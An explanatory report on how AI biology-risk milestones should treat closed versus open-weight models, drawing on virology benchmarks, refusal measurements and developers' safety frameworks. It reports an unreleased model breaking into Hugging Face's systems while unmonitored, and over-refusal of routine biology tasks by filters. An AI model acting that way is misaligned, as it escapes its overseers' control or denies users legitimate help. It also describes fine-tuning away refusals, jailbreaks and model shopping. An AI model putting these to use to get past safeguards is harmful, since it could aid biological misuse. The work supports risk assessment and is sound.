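# Should AI biology milestones count closed models, or only open-weight ones?

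## What biology milestones are and why access to the model matters

An AI biology milestone is a stated level of AI performance on a biology task that forecasters and policymakers use as a sign that the risk of someone using AI to help cause an epidemic has changed. A typical milestone is "An AI model matches expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting." Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain published biology, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed, which could help a vaccine researcher or a would-be attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, these models now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. How much this raises the real danger remains very uncertain.

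A milestone needs a resolution criterion, which is the written condition that settles a forecasting question as yes or no. Small differences in wording matter. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, would resolve yes if OpenAI reported, by the end of 2025, a system with a "pre-mitigation" score of High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. "Pre-mitigation" means before safeguards, so a model could meet the condition even if its public version refused every dangerous request. During 2025, OpenAI began to treat two systems, GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, as High capability, but according to the *International AI Safety Report* it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence. A careful criterion would specify in advance whether a precautionary label counts as a reported score.

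### Why forecasters use test scores

Attacks are so rare that if forecasters asked about them directly, even ten years of waiting would barely show whether AI had multiplied the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. At that rate, a decade would pass without such an epidemic about 97% of the time. If AI made the yearly risk five times higher, that would still happen about 86% of the time.

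The lack of precedent also makes direct estimates hard. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* draws on past bioterrorism cases, survey forecasts and expert interviews, but it still needed comparison cases from other fields for events that have never happened.

People can check test scores now. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, keeps a public dashboard of model results on more than a dozen biology measures and updates it as new models appear. Estimating risk from a score also requires judging how much more likely an epidemic becomes once models perform that well. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to make that judgment for each scenario. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post, also starts with dates for capability thresholds, as groundwork for a later estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

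### The Virology Capabilities Test

A common test for such milestones is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. The developers wanted to measure tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up at the bench or from colleagues and seldom find in textbooks.

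SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least one year of graduate-level research, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions under double-blind conditions, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. They cover virology methods with dual-use potential (methods that could be used in an attack as well as in beneficial research) and some closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

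The questions can be open-ended, or they can list statements from which the test-taker must select all the correct ones. Guessing rarely works in the second format. Five statements, for example, allow 31 selections of one or more, and only one earns credit.

For a human baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions that matched the specialties they had declared. They could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those two percentages come from different sets of questions, so the fairer comparison is the one on matched questions, where o3 beat 94% of the experts. (The figure is 95% in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the week the test came out.)

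Specialists get fewer than a quarter of the questions in their own field right. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than its researchers had expected. A model trained on scattered papers, forums and patents has absorbed something closer to the combined view of many people.

"Matches expert virologists" also doesn't specify which experts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, though the test that showed this wasn't published until fourteen months later. The model o3 met a much higher standard, and in April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test. The Forecasting Research Institute set its threshold at the performance of the best of five teams of virologists. Most of its panel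 expected no model to reach that level until after 2030, but when the institute checked with SecureBio, it found that o3 had already reached it.

A high test score does not by itself mean that a model enables an attack. SecureBio says the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se," because it covers standard techniques that laboratories use every day for beneficial work. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai, a member of SecureBio's own AI team, calls the test "pretty limited" because it covers only single-turn conversations. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to perform complex procedures by hand. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared forecasts with the results of a randomized laboratory trial and found that AI models helped novices less than most respondents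 had predicted.

### Closed and open-weight models

Even as a rough proxy, a score means different things depending on who can use the model. The AI Frontiers commentary treats the danger as a product of how many people have the relevant skill, whether any of them intends harm, and how severe the harm could be. By its count, a few hundred virologists from top programs have had the skill, and they have shown no wish to start a pandemic. A chatbot could extend that skill to hundreds of millions of people. It concludes that limiting access is the main way to limit the risk, and a developer's ability to do so depends first on how it releases the model.

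A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model answers a request. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, such as a chat app or a connection for other software. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models open source, but most of their developers don't release the training code and data. In a middle case, the developer of a closed model lets customers fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, but the altered model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still inspect it or shut it off.

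### Which safeguards survive a download

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use. Developers can put safeguards in the weights or in the service around the model, but only those in the weights come with a downloaded copy.

| Safeguard | How it works | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of knowledge | The developer keeps hazardous material out of the training data, or trains the finished model to lose it | Stays in the weights, though further training may restore the knowledge |
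| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Stays in the weights until a user trains or edits it away |
| Service filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers on the developer's servers | Gone |
| Account checks and monitoring | The developer vets users, watches for patterns of misuse and closes accounts | Gone |

Open-weight models do come with some protection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own evaluation. But refusal training changes a model's behavior without removing its knowledge, which *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, treats as central to the biosecurity problem. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals or find a copy with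 them already removed. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but these don't apply to users who run the model on their own hardware.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the means to respond to misuse. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The company can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. If a tester finds a new way past the safeguards, the developer of a closed model can fix the problem for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a fixed version that nobody has to install.

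An open-weight release cannot be recalled. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post their weights, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts that as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A takedown does little against a determined person once others have saved the files or posted them elsewhere. Altered copies spread in the same way, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that one person's work in removing the safeguards can therefore reach many users. But it adds that the largest models take serious hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors.

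### One milestone, several possible dates

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to a limited set of trusted organizations on June 26, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests run before the release with the service filters off, in which the model outscored every human expert on the VCT. The evaluators also asked it to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening DNA-synthesis companies apply to their orders. The version meant for launch refused outright. The evaluators also tested a version without filters or trained refusals, which testers call "helpful-only" or "railfree" and use to measure a model's full capability. It completed the task on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that a malicious user would find inconvenient in practice.

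A model can pass the VCT and still refuse dangerous work, partly because the test leaves out the most hazardous material. When SecureBio ran the test on the pre-release GPT-5.5, again with the service filters off, the model did not refuse any questions.

Now suppose another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same VCT score some months later. Something similar happened in August 2025, four months after o3's result, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own assessment, in which the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk.

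A forecaster who has asked when AI will match expert virologists must now choose a date, which depends on both the score and the rule for counting it. Under the capability rule, the milestone is met when any model reaches it in a test with safeguards off. Under the deployment rule, it is met when an ordinary user can get that performance from a model with its safeguards on. Under the open-weight rule, it is met only when a downloadable model reaches it.

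## Three rules for which models count, and the case for each

The same model can meet a milestone under one rule and miss it under another. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, on November 17, 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a task in which the model tries to get genetic sequences past the screening of DNA orders. The helpful-only version scored 69.8%. Every version with the full safeguards meant for customers refused every request. The model would have met a hypothetical milestone of 60% on this task under the capability rule but missed it under the deployment rule. Under the open-weight rule, it would not have counted because outsiders cannot download it.

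| Rule | What a tester measures | When the milestone resolves yes | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rule | The model's best performance, with safeguards off | Any model reaches the score, even one that its developer never releases | Too early: malicious users may have no way to get that performance |
| Deployment rule | What an ordinary user gets from the product, with refusals and blocked answers counted as failures | A product in public use delivers the score | Either way: a brief lapse in the filters can resolve it early, and a weakness that testers missed can make it late |
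| Open-weight rule | The performance of a downloadable model, ideally with its trained refusals removed | A model with public weights reaches the score | Too late: nobody can recall the model by then |

How much each error matters depends on what the milestone is for. A health ministry deciding when to prepare can tolerate an early alarm, but a forecaster estimating the chance of an attack this year needs to know which models attackers can use this year.

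### The case for counting any model

The main argument for the capability rule is that it gives governments some notice before anyone can download a model that performs equally well, because closed models usually reach a score first. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, name work that could be done in that time, such as wider screening of commercial DNA orders. They add that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. Developers can use the notice too. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology, it described the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls.

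The rule that should resolve first can still resolve late, because the notice it gives depends on when models are tested. There was a fourteen-month wait for Gemini 1.5 Pro's result, for example. Testers can also underrate a model. In the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best work, such as having it reason step by step, though it thought a serious underestimate unlikely.

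A second argument is that a closed model's weights can be stolen, and a thief who copied them would have something close to an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) treats theft, like ordinary use of the product, as a route to catastrophe. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that could help small teams make known kinds of biological weapon. For models that could help produce new kinds, it recommends security at roughly level 4 on the five-level scale from RAND, a research organization.

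The possibility of theft is a reason to give closed models some weight, though less than models anyone can already download. A stolen model reaches fewer people than a publicly released one, unless the thief shares the files. But a group able to steal a frontier model is more likely than most to have the hardware and staff to run it.

Safeguards can also fail without any theft. Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse have passed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, and that developers distribute them "with safeguards that can be consistently circumvented." If that were true of every closed model, a milestone would fall on nearly the same date under the capability and deployment rules for a determined user. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are more mixed. With the service filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of the screening-evasion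 requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The versions with full safeguards still blocked everything. SecureBio adds that the model's own refusals still matter, because a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards) could defeat the filters, and because developers may turn them off for trusted customers.

Insiders may also have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and may be able to alter the model itself. Under its threshold for AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that developers plan for malicious employees with the highest level of access, and it wants controls that bind even the chief executive. Its biology thresholds have no equivalent recommendation. In May 2025 Anthropic also revised a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard,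 which is among the protections its current biology plans promise to maintain or improve. A company can therefore meet its own standard while only partly protecting against misuse by insiders. Few people have such access, which limits how much insiders can add to an estimate of risk.

A model can do damage before it has any customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was a cybersecurity failure rather than a biological one, but neither the deployment rule nor the open-weight rule would have counted the model.

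The main objection is that a capability milestone can be met without any change in what the public can do. Someone who reads that AI now matches expert virologists may conclude that the danger has risen, even though a developer has only run an internal test. After several such alarms, officials may start ignoring them. The usual reply is that a capability result should prompt a second inquiry into safeguards, and the two largest developers of closed models have built their own policies that way.

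### How OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds

Both companies first ask what a model can do and then decide what protection it needs. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could carry out the full process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a High model, and security controls while it develops one. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security.

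OpenAI's definition of High compares a model's help with what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so it doesn't measure how much the model adds to what people already have. A free open-weight model that already gives the same help in 2026 doesn't affect whether a new model qualifies. The definition also doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that it could be 0.01% or all of them. A forecasting question that resolves when OpenAI declares a model High lets OpenAI decide what share is enough.

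Anthropic also has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to new weapons, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The policy lists protections for each threshold. Those for the lower one include filters, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security for the model weights.

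Neither company treats a High model, or one past Anthropic's lower threshold, as unfit for release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed an existing threshold once the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. The 2026 version keeps this order but is less definite. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so the threshold is awkward to use as a resolution criterion.

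OpenAI is also rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced this in August, following the Hugging Face breach and signs that its Astra model might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that this required stronger safeguards, so the capability still came before the protection.

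These policies are good evidence for using the capability rule to decide when to start preparing. A developer that waited to see whether customers could get dangerous help would start building safeguards after it needed them. The policies are much weaker evidence that a model over the threshold is dangerous in use. OpenAI judges that separately, by estimating how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place.

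### The case for counting only downloadable models

Attackers can only use models they can get, and a company that learns of misuse can withdraw a closed model. AI Lab Watch considers biological and cyber misuse of closed models relatively low-stakes for this reason, since small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before anything larger. This argument may be weaker for biology than for fraud or hacking, which can grow case by case, because the first successful release of a contagious pathogen could itself be the large-scale event.

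The stronger argument is that someone refused by one model can use another. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a test of how models respond to hazardous biology questions, finds the strongest safeguards in a handful of very capable closed models. It argues that even these safeguards offer little practical security if people can freely download a model that is also highly capable and far more permissive. Protection then depends on the weakest safeguards among the models good enough for an attacker's purpose.

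A permissive model that gives bad advice is a poor substitute for a capable closed one, so safeguards on closed models still limit access to whatever the best open-weight models cannot yet do. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. On that view, safeguards on closed models delay access to a given level of performance, and a milestone under the open-weight rule marks the end of that delay.

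Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that without advance testing, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. By then it may be too late to do much. Özcan et al. also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would judge too dangerous to release.

Supporters of the open-weight rule reply that developers can test a model before publishing its weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, did this in 2026 with GLM-5.3. It gave access first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release leaves time to act, but only if the developer chooses one, and Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for such decisions in mid-2025.

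The other reply is that forecasters can see an open-weight milestone coming, because a closed model will usually have reached the same score some months earlier. That is true, but the warning then comes from the capability rule. The open-weight rule works well for dating a lasting change in access, but it is a poor warning on its own. It also doesn't account for attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards.

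### The case for testing what users actually get

The deployment rule measures access directly. A tester opens an ordinary account, uses the product as the company sells it and records the responses. Developers get credit only for safeguards that work in practice. The capability rule doesn't account for safeguards, and the open-weight rule rests on the assumption that closed models' safeguards are good enough.

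Published scores usually can't show whether a milestone of this kind has been met. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test with its filters off, but SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score and says the result does not describe the help users can get under full safeguards. Suppose a product's filters blocked 70% of the questions and the model answered 61% of the rest correctly. The published score would still be 61%, but a user would get right answers to about 18% of the whole test, less than the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged.

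A tester also has to decide who counts as an ordinary user. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes ordinary users as people who do not alter a model's weights but may use published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. A product could pass a test that uses only plain questions and fail one that allows those tools. The tester must then decide whether to include vetted researchers, since some developers relax the filters for them. If they are included, the deployment rule becomes much more like the capability rule.

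The standard objection is that safeguards change, so a milestone could be true in March and false in May without a new model being released. On October 30, SecureBio told OpenAI about the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused only 2.1% of requests. On November 6, SecureBio received updated versions, including one that refused every request with the filters still off. Customers would not have noticed the change, because the full safeguards blocked the task throughout. But products already on sale change too. Over three months, SecureBio saw Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro begin to refuse many more hazardous questions, while two competitors' models refused fewer.

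Someone who favors the deployment rule can argue that a useful measure should change when access changes, because the risk has changed too. That works for a dashboard updated weekly, but a forecasting question resolves only once. If it resolves on the first success, a filter failure lasting one day counts as much as a year of open access. If it requires success on repeated tests over several weeks, it can miss a short lapse that an attacker was ready to exploit. Missing a short lapse is probably the smaller error, because someone planning and troubleshooting laboratory work is likely to need help more than once.

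Open-weight models raise a different problem for the deployment rule. Taken literally, the rule requires testing them with their safeguards on, so a model that refuses dangerous questions would not meet the milestone, even though anyone can download it and try to remove the refusals.

### A lower bar for open weights

In a framework published in November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI deal with this problem by testing the two kinds of model differently. Under the framework, evaluators can assess a closed model as the developer deploys it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, but should assess an open-weight model by its worst case, the most a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training.

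They also want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models, so that a release would raise concern at a level that would be tolerable in a closed product. They argue that safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk from a closed model, provided the company governs itself well. An open-weight release also reaches everyone at once, from casual users to teams with resources comparable to an AI developer's. The recommendation would apply to Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models.

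The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* instead scales some precautions to the distance between a new release and the best closed models, so a release well below that frontier needs only light evaluation. If an open-weight model matched expert virologists a year after the first closed model did, it would look modest beside the newest closed models, even though anyone could download expert-level help for the first time. The comparison also assumes that attackers can already get such help from closed models, which safeguards are meant to prevent. The framework does set fixed red lines for biological risk and requires delaying any release that crosses one, but whether they would cover this model depends on where they are set.

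*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the most direct challenge to treating open and closed models differently. Gomes argues that a malicious user can fine-tune away a closed model's safeguards wherever the service lets customers fine-tune it. That same risk is the usual justification for restricting open weights. He cites experiments by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safety training of both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. As few as ten training examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability in place.

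He is right about trained refusals. Concordia AI and Z.AI themselves concede that fine-tuning services can override safeguards even in hosted models. But the evidence on closed models comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, and it concerns only one layer of protection. A company that hosts a fine-tuned model still has its other controls, and in the GPT-6.2 Astra tests the service filters still worked when the model itself had almost stopped refusing. A customer's fine-tuned model would get the same protection only if the developer applied those filters to it. A developer can also decline to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models.

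Gomes's wider argument also depends on hosted models having some protection that downloaded ones lack. He warns that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will move from services that someone can at least partly audit to places with very little oversight. Gomes has shown that secret weights alone don't make a closed model safe, so a deployment test should include any fine-tuning service that ordinary customers can buy, but he has not shown that hosted and downloaded models carry equal risk.

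## What safeguards on closed models change

As the GPT-6.2 Astra tests showed, a closed model's score depends on which safeguards are on. A developer can turn off a service filter without changing the model. Trained refusals are in the weights, so the developer has to supply a separate version of the model for a helpful-only test.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats an evaluation result as describing a whole system, including the model's instructions, tools and safeguards (NTI 2026). GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on their safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, because safeguards may differ between plans or platforms.

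### What each safeguard sees and misses

A model trained to refuse can judge a request only from the conversation. In April 2026, three biologists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's service filters off. The model usually recognized high-risk requests and gave general direction instead of practical detail. Some refusals weakened when the testers described a harmless purpose. In one reply, the model said it would help only if the goal was legitimate, then continued as if the tester had confirmed that it was. SecureBio concluded that the model's caution probably limits the help novices get, but that experienced researchers may still benefit from the general direction.

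A model can also give much of the answer while refusing. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at SecureBio's DNA-screening task, but it typically still submitted something partly correct. In a protein-design test, it sometimes declined the request, suggested a safer alternative, and then met the original goal by working through that alternative.

A provider's filters can catch unsafe answers that the model itself doesn't refuse to give. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway. OpenAI also scans certain conversations and blocks output that crosses its safety limits.

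Filters can block harmless requests because they contain alarming words. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of routine research tasks and tasks with a concealed hazard. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* attributes this partly to safeguards that respond to the wording of a request and miss hazards in the underlying biology.

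OpenAI had red-teamers (testers who act as attackers) attempt six tasks based on new kinds of biological threat, and it reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI worries less about any single miss because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

If an attacker needed answers to five such prompts, and each had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, all five would get through on the first try about once in a million times. In practice the chances are not independent, since a user can try again and a wording that works once may work on the next request. OpenAI therefore spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Determined users sometimes get past safeguards, so a forecaster cannot tell from the 93.5% figure alone how long safeguards would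 delay an attacker.

Account checks and monitoring use information from beyond a single conversation, such as who the customer is, where they connect from and what they have asked over several weeks. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For models under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside its real-time filters. Much of this work happens after the model has answered, and a banned user can return under another name.

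Outside testers rarely measure access controls or monitoring after release. GovAI finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't cover either one. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure their resistance to attack.

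### How refusals change a score

When a model refuses a test question, the tester has to decide how to score the refusal. Counting it as wrong gives the raw score. Leaving it out gives the refusal-corrected score, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%. OpenAI sometimes counts refusals as correct to get an upper limit on what the model might know.

How refusals are scored can decide whether a model meets a threshold. OpenAI has a 60-question multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with a threshold of 80% based on the experts' most common answers. GPT-5.4 scored 65%, or 83.8% with refusals and evasive answers counted as correct. The difference implies that it refused or evaded 18.8% of the questions and answered about 80% of the rest correctly (65/81.2).

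| Treatment of refused questions | GPT-5.4's score | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 65% | Below |
| Left out | About 80% | Level |
| Counted as correct | 83.8% | Above |

Refusals can also reverse a ranking. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its raw and refusal-corrected scores were both 52.0%. SecureBio also gave it the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of that test and scored 64.7%. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had higher refusal-corrected scores, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused more than 90%. With refusals counted as wrong, Opus 4 could score no more than 10%, and GPT-5.4 could reach 65% only by answering every other question correctly.

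A refusal-corrected score estimates capability fairly only if the refused questions are about as hard as the answered ones. That is doubtful, because a model is most likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous. Opus 4's corrected score is based on less than a tenth of the test. SecureBio fades a result on its charts when a model refuses more than 25% of the questions, and a forecasting question could use the same limit.

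Partial refusals make even the corrected score hard to define. In the protein-design test, SecureBio excluded every run in which GPT-5.5 stated a refusal, including runs where it then completed part of the task. On one task the model stated a refusal in every run, so there were no runs left for a corrected score, although the raw score was above zero.

If a model refuses every task and gives no help, neither score can be used to judge its capability. With their safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate and other leading models all refused SecureBio's DNA-screening task, but Sol's helpful-only version set the record on it. A tester who saw only the refusals couldn't have distinguished the most capable model SecureBio had tried from one that couldn't even start the task.

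### How often models refuse

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals directly, using 542 prompts that fifteen experts with PhDs wrote by hand for this SecureBio benchmark. The experts intended models to refuse 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics from anyone outside specially vetted safety testing. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a model should explain only to verified scientists. The remaining 144 cover harmless biology, including topics that sound risky, and a model should answer them all.

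The team sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers, as a single message and without tools. If the developer's service blocked a request, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the response contained the substance of the requested information. A warning followed by the information counted as an answer.

Refusal rates on the 398 hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% before anyone had tried to alter it. Closed models varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% and its older Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%, because the company had concentrated its strongest protections on its most capable models. The same topic, which the team does not name, accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that each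 of the four most cautious models answered.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's strict refusals extended to harmless prompts. It answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to dangerous topics. GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio tested after its limited release, answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, although OpenAI calls the safeguards for that launch its most robust yet. The gap may partly reflect different policies, since a developer may not agree with SecureBio about which dual-use questions to refuse.

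Refusal rates also moved quickly. SecureBio tested four closed models in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused in May | Refused on July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini became much stricter between May and July because of changes to the service around the model. A filter on Google's service produced none of Gemini's refusals in May and almost all of them by July. Gemini's answers to harmless prompts barely changed, so the added strictness affected ordinary users little.

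Marshall and colleagues also asked how many hazardous prompts someone could get answered by trying several models, which they call "model shopping." DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The four closed models in the July test together answered about 60%.

BioTIER doesn't grade whether answers are correct or useful, so a model that refuses few plain questions may still give little useful information. It also doesn't test jailbreaks, longer conversations or languages other than English, so a more persistent user might get help from a model with a high refusal rate.

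These tests leave a gap for the deployment rule. The Virology Capabilities Test grades the quality of answers but leaves out most of the material that a model should refuse, while BioTIER covers that material without grading quality. A tester can't multiply the two results, because they come from different questions. Measuring how much dangerous help a product gives would require both kinds of scoring on the same prompts.

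### Whether safeguards stop novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants without a science or engineering background worked on written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically completed one coding task each under a single condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

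Using the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate," is a ratio of odds, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of those percentages. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored about 22%. The models often did better alone than novices did using them.

The finding about safeguards is less firm. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI access "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information despite safeguards. In the body of the paper, 89.6% is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, and the researchers used AI models to analyze what participants had written. That share could include someone who met a refusal, switched to another model and never mentioned it.

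Participants could easily switch between OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models from mid-2025, and compare their answers. When SecureBio ran BioTIER in 2026, o3 refused 73.1% of the hazardous prompts, but models in the Gemini 2.5 series refused about 10%. Claude Opus 4, which launched with stricter biology protections, became available halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

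The tasks also included little that the safeguards would block. Some came from general biology tests, and the virology test leaves out the most hazardous material. Participants reached the models through a tool the researchers supplied, so the study provides little evidence about whether a developer would have noticed and banned an ordinary customer doing the same work. Participants knew whether they had AI help, and nobody had to do laboratory work.

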